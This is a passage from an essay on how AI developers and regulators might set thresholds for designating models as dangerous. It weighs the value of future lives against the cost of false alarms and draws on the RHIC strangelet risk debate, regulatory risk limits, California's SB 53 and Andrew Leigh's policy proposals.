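People often act on chances as small as one in a million. Shulman and Thornley note that an American has about a 1-in-3.6-million chance of dying in a car on any given day, and seat belts are still worth wearing. The reply therefore works when K is small or moderate, but it fails when K is in the tens of thousands or more, because designation then has to be worthwhile even when it almost certainly achieves nothing.

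A developer could instead consider the combined effect of a policy across many models. If a thousand models each had a 1-in-a-million chance of causing an extinction that designation would prevent, designating all of them would remove a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Ignoring each model's risk because it is small would leave that whole risk in place. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism can survive even if we ignore small probabilities, according to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. Considering many decisions together is one way it could. But the total loss from false alarms also grows a thousandfold, so considering the models together changes which probabilities are large enough to count and leaves p\* the same.

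A different objection, from the forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, is that preventing near-term extinction makes worthless futures less likely but need not make astronomically valuable ones more likely. The post suggests that prevention mostly leads to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies a year later. It compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is probably still in the house and not on Mars.

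This objection seems wrong for the pandemic in the running example. If designation prevents the pandemic, the world has the same chance of a long future as it would have had without that model. The objection works only if something else would probably end humanity soon afterwards, and the background extinction risk h already accounts for that.

### Not knowing the long-run effects

Designation may have other effects that last just as long. It might set a precedent for stricter regulation, push work towards the military, delay a vaccine or teach the public to distrust warnings. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from ordinary ignorance. Almost any act affects which children are born, but we have no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. We can't assume that effects cancel when, as with designation,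 there are serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them.

Suppose a model is 10% likely to have the dangerous ability, and designating it has a one-in-a-million chance of directly preventing extinction. If designation's indirect effects could raise or lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, they could be ten times as important as the direct effect the developer intends. For someone with a very large K, the threshold would be 100% if the indirect effects raised the risk by that much and zero if they lowered it by that much. A larger K doesn't settle which threshold is right, because it multiplies the direct and indirect effects equally.

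Someone with a small K has less of this problem, because losses to people now alive are a larger part of the decision and easier to predict. That is a reason to be suspicious of thresholds that depend almost entirely on the far future. But it doesn't justify ignoring future people, since the long-run effects of releasing the model are just as hard to predict as those of withholding it.

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models a related problem. Each year there is some chance, r, that an unrelated event wipes out the difference an action made. In the running example, r works like the background extinction risk h, and includes it. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* prefers Tarsney's approach to Thorstad's because it allows for uncertainty about r.

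As with h, the average K then depends mostly on the lowest values of r. Tarsney finds a robust case for longtermism if people simply maximise expected value, but on some views about the world the case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains.

### Uncertainty between moral views

A developer may also be unsure whether missing future lives count as a loss. If they are 99% confident in the person-affecting view, with a K of zero, and give 1% to a total view with a K of one million, the average K is 10,000 and p\* is 0.001%. The threshold then depends almost entirely on a view they think is 99% likely to be wrong.

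Beckstead and Thomas argue that this problem is general. If people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, then anyone who gives any credence to a reckless theory must be reckless too, even if they find fanaticism absurd and admit only a small chance of being wrong.

Averaging K puts both views on a common scale by assuming that they value a present life equally, which neither view justifies. A different scale could be used, but it would need a justification too. Choosing one to keep the total view from deciding the threshold amounts to limiting that view's influence, and it would be more honest to set the limit openly.

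### Rules that limit the stakes

The table compares four such rules in the running example. The last rule takes a weighted average of the thresholds that two views imply, with 80% of the weight on a person-affecting view and 20% on a view with the K shown.

| Rule | K = 0 | K = 25 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with no limit | 9.1% | 0.38% | 0.00001% |
| Cap K at 10 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
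| Ignore any p below 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Avoid the worst case | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed share for each moral view | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

**A cap on K** limits the value of any future to some multiple of the value of present lives. It keeps the rest of the calculation, so better evidence about p, q or F still changes the decision. But it removes the difference between losing a future worth ten times as much as present lives and losing one worth a million times as much. Someone who holds the total view will think this leaves out nearly everything that matters.

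The size of the cap is also arbitrary, and a cap of 100 would lower p\* to 0.1%. A developer must then decide whether to cap K before or after averaging across possible futures. If there is a 1% chance that K is one million and a 99% chance that it is zero, capping the average at 10 gives a p\* of 0.9%. Capping each possible value at 10 before averaging gives a K of 0.1 and a p\* of 8.3%, which gives much less weight to unlikely but enormous futures.

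**A probability floor** is easier to use because nobody has to value the future precisely, but it leaves out q. Suppose a model has a 0.9% chance of having a much more dangerous ability that would lead to a preventable extinction one time in ten. The expected loss is about 7 million present lives, yet the model still could not be designated under a 1% floor. Weitzman objects to such cut-offs in climate policy because they treat small, uncertain probabilities as if they were zero.

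A floor also gives developers a reason to divide a large risk into small ones. If each of five models has an independent 0.9% chance of having the ability, the chance that at least one has it is about 4.4%, but no single model reaches the floor.

A worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing the model without safeguards is extinction, and the worst outcome of designation is a needless restriction, so the rule always favours designation. Because it needs no estimate of K or p, the rule is attractive when nobody trusts those estimates, but it also makes tests useless, just as an infinite K does. If a false alarm could also lead to extinction, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule can't choose between them.

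In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the maximin rule is generally a terrible guide to regulation, but can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is disastrous. Developers are seldom that ignorant. They can't estimate p precisely, but they can usually tell a model that might be dangerous from one that almost certainly isn't.

**A fixed share for each moral view** stops any view from dominating just because it implies the largest stakes. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Averaging thresholds is a crude version of this. The average barely changes if a view's K is one million instead of 25, and this method can be much less cautious than averaging K. With equal shares for a K of zero and a K of 25, the average threshold is 4.7%, whereas the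 average K of 12.5 gives a threshold of 0.74%.

Delegates in a real parliament could bargain. Those who care about the far future might accept a high threshold for models with a very low q in return for a low threshold for models with a high q. That would protect the future better than a fixed average, but the result would depend on the bargaining rules as well as the shares.

The cap seems the best suited of the four to a threshold. At the base values, it gives almost the same p\* as a 1% floor, but if q rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the cap lowers p\* to 0.009% while the floor keeps it at 1%. A cap also answers part of the democratic objection to longtermism, because voters could debate one number that limits what future people can demand of them. Developers would still have to choose that number before they knew which models it would restrict; otherwise they could adjust it to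 permit a release they already wanted.

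## How limits on catastrophic risk in use treat future lives

Long before AI developers did, physicists had to decide how small a chance of destroying the world is acceptable. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter with an unusual mix of quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth.

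According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director asked four physicists to study this and other disaster scenarios. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for a delay. A delay might have helped CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### What the published limits allowed

The committee and a group at CERN both looked for natural versions of the experiment. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz reasoned in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that cosmic rays sometimes collide in space much as gold nuclei do in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside new stars and blow them up. Astronomers see few exploding stars, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below about 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk over the collider's planned ten years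 is at most 1 in 50 million. They concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their limit allows, running for 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also objected that 1 in 50 million is not a small risk when six billion lives are at stake. The table shows the expected number of deaths each limit allows.

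| Evidence | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon has survived cosmic rays (least cautious assumptions) | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Few stars explode | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon has survived (intermediate assumptions) | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon has survived (most cautious assumptions) | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. But Kent thinks that if a limit is the only reassurance we have, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He was sure that the US government would not have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, on the usual assumption that people dislike risk. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

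The first version of the committee's report described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected that the committee had misunderstood what the Moon's survival shows. On the most cautious assumptions in that version, if the collider were certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly not have survived. If the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a high risk but not a risk of 1 in 10,000. The committee later refined its figures and withdrew the claim of a comfortable margin.

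Kent found one earlier case of someone naming an acceptable risk. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so this limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that the real risk was far lower.

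### Kent's limits with and without future lives

To find a stricter standard, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste. The country's radiation protection board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The board was considering accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five as a round figure. A one-in-a-million chance of five deaths is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by six billion people, with no value placed on future lives, gives a limit on the risk of extinction of about 10^−15 a year, or one in a million billion.

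He then supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each living for 100 years. That makes 10^17 future lives, or ten million for each person alive. If they all count equally, the limit falls by the same factor, to 10^−22 a year.

In the running example's terms, Kent assumes a K of about ten million, which requires almost no background extinction risk. With Stern's risk of 0.1% a year, K is 25 and the limit tightens only to about 4 × 10^−17.

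Kent noted that the radiation board also wanted future people to have at least as much protection as people now alive. But someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept that rule too, because it concerns people who will exist and might drink contaminated water. Kent recognised that it is hard to say who is harmed when future people never exist. He suggested asking people whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, and thought that policy should follow the majority's answer, though nobody then knew what it was. In later experiments by Schubert and colleagues, most people answered no unless the researchers prompted them to think about the future.

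The importance of one of the collider's slower disaster scenarios depends almost entirely on this question. In that scenario, a strangelet takes up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, and evidence from exploding stars shows only that the risk is at most 1 in 500,000. If the destruction took even a few centuries, nobody now alive would die from it, so with a K of zero there would be almost no reason to prevent it.

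### Objections to such strict limits

Kent's calculation leaves out the experiment's benefits, and he accepted that this might make his limits too strict. A discovery at the collider could have a small chance of saving many future lives, which would offset part of the risk.

In the running example, where q is 1 in 100,000, a limit of 10^−15 on the extinction risk from one model would require designation whenever the probability of a dangerous ability is above 1 in 10 billion. The threshold from expected costs is 9.1% on the same assumption that future people count for nothing. The limit is almost a billion times as strict, even before K is included, because it leaves out the cost of false alarms. Radiation policy may be a poor guide when safety costs much more than it does at a waste site.

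Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed a weaker standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at 10^−8 to 10^−9 a year. He was not persuaded by the test, because one danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. We may also be able to deflect asteroids.

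The committee mainly argued that theory excludes the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of its report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough, the collider must be able to make them, and they must be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely, and a disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. The four physicists concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the disaster scenarios. They declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and added that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

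Kent replied that this position might be defensible, but that the laboratory had made a different case to the public. He did not try to assess the theory. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the possible outcome is global catastrophe.

If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is 10^−12. That is 100 times Kent's limit for a ten-year experiment. Probably no one could be confident enough in an argument to show that an experiment meets that limit. If so, making the limit ten million times stricter for the sake of future people would change nothing in practice.

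The physicists' reply is convincing about strangelets, but AI developers can't make the same argument. No law of physics prevents a model from helping a novice make a pandemic agent, and developers have no evidence of safety comparable to the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions.

Kent's advice about procedure is easier to apply to AI. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and the debate to include experts with no stake in the outcome. He did not expect everyone to settle on one number.

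### From a limit on risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues also want AI companies and regulators to set limits in advance, because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to decide that its risk is acceptable. They call such a limit a risk threshold. It states how likely a harm of a given size may be, and they would use it to derive a capability threshold in three steps:

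1. Choose the risk threshold.
2. Trace the ways in which a model could lead to the harm. For a biological attack, this includes who might attempt one, what help they would need from the model, and what else could stop them.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose a regulator allows each model at most a 1-in-100-million chance of causing human extinction. If q is 1 in 100,000, a developer would have to designate any model that is more than 0.1% likely to have the dangerous ability.

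That limit contains a hidden judgement about the future. With the example's original cost of a false alarm, 0.1% is the right threshold only if K is about 99. If false alarms cost a tenth as much, K must be about 9. Two officials could therefore agree on the limit while disagreeing about future people by a factor of 11.

Which risks the limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

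Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a company to decide whether to release a model based on a risk threshold alone. They want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. Crossing a risk threshold could also trigger further tests or a report to the regulator.

### How regulators choose acceptable risks

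Koessler and colleagues find three main ways regulators decide what risk is acceptable. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. A few compare costs and benefits systematically, as maritime regulators do.

Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to extinction risk. Many regulators let an activity expose an individual to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. A project with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would meet that limit for every person on Earth, although it would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. Because the limit is set for each person separately, it applies equally to 8,000 scattered deaths a year and a small chance that nobody is left.

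Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so someone copying a limit could justify almost any number by choosing the right industry. These industries mostly deal with accidents after which people rebuild, so their regulators have had little reason to decide what a lost future is worth.

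The Dutch nuclear limit shows that a rule can be very strict about extinction without counting future lives. It allows an accident that kills ten people with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident with 100 times as many deaths, the allowed probability is 10,000 times lower. Nobody designed this rule for human extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about 2 × 10^−23 a year. That is even stricter than Kent's limit with 10^17 future lives, only because the allowed probability falls so steeply as the number of deaths rises.

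Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI regulators may need to compare costs and benefits, because no other industry offers similar benefits. They say this requires hard judgements about the value of future generations, a human life and the environment, and about how cautious to be under great uncertainty. They point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly when they release models, but think regulators have more legitimacy to make them because the public bears the risk.

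### Minimum harms in AI rules

Laws can avoid these judgements by stating only how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these risks include expert-level help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that escape their developers' control.

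The law took effect in January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A minimum makes sense for that purpose because legislators who disagree about future generations can all agree that a developer should look into a risk of 51 deaths, and human extinction is above the minimum too.

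A minimum also keeps unbounded stakes out of the law. An event that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone count equally as catastrophic, so nobody can use an enormous K to demand that the law treat every model as dangerous. But the minimum gives a developer no guidance on how much more evidence of safety to require when the worst outcome is extinction. The developer still has to decide, and can do so without disclosing how much weight it gives to future people, whereas a cap on K would at least put a number on that weight.

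The word "material" leaves a similar choice open. If a risk is material only above a fixed probability, a small chance of extinction might not count while a somewhat larger chance of 51 deaths would. If the required probability is lower when the harm is greater, someone has to decide how much lower, which again requires a view about the value of what would be lost.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires safety measures for the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of "their severity and probability". A regulator could take "severity" to mean only deaths or to include the loss of future generations as well, and the choice would change what counts as proportionate.

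As a bill, New York's RAISE Act had a narrower causation test than California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the bill as requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Such a test can exclude unlikely disasters, however bad they would be.

Most company policies have not stated an acceptable probability of harm. When Koessler and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024, all three defined their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but they did not specify a likelihood and severity of harm. Outsiders can't tell from the wording of a threshold such as meaningful help for a novice whether the company thought carefully about extinction or didn't consider it.

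The hidden valuation matters more in deciding whether to hold back a model that already has cheap filters than in deciding whether to add those filters, which may be worth having even if K is zero.

Legislators could make the value placed on future lives easier to see by adding a second level of harm, with a lower acceptable probability, for events from which humanity could not recover. They would have to choose how much lower, and voters could then question that choice.

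### Leigh's proposals

In his Australian Treasury lecture of May 2026, Andrew Leigh argues that future people deserve weight in such decisions, which is an unusual argument for a serving minister to make. He observes that people not yet born can't bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, and that a government gets little credit for preventing a disaster.

Leigh sets out five priorities for policy. Governments should ask how a new technology changes the yearly risk of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. They should take prevention more seriously and build institutions that stop dangerous capabilities from getting far ahead of safety. They should also cooperate internationally, and he thinks Australia could have the most influence by specialising in a field such as biosecurity or evaluating AI models. Economists should study humanity's survival as seriously as they study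 efficiency and equality.

The measures he discusses for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing laboratories that handle dangerous germs, monitoring wastewater and preparing vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly. For AI, he favours testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards, and researching how to make them understandable and keep them under control. Most of these measures could pass a cost-benefit test even with K at zero.

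Leigh's first priority is a useful question, but governments can't settle much with it without a further judgement. If two policies bring the same benefits, a government can choose the one with the lower risk of extinction. If the safer policy also means slower growth or later medical advances, the government has to decide how much risk reduction is worth that loss. Leigh proposes no limit on the yearly risk and no figure for the value of future generations.

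That gap matters most for his suggestion that governments slow down or closely scrutinise the use of AI to build better AI. He thinks this could be well worth a modest delay in progress. But a much smaller cut in extinction risk would justify the delay for someone with a large K than for someone who counts only present people.
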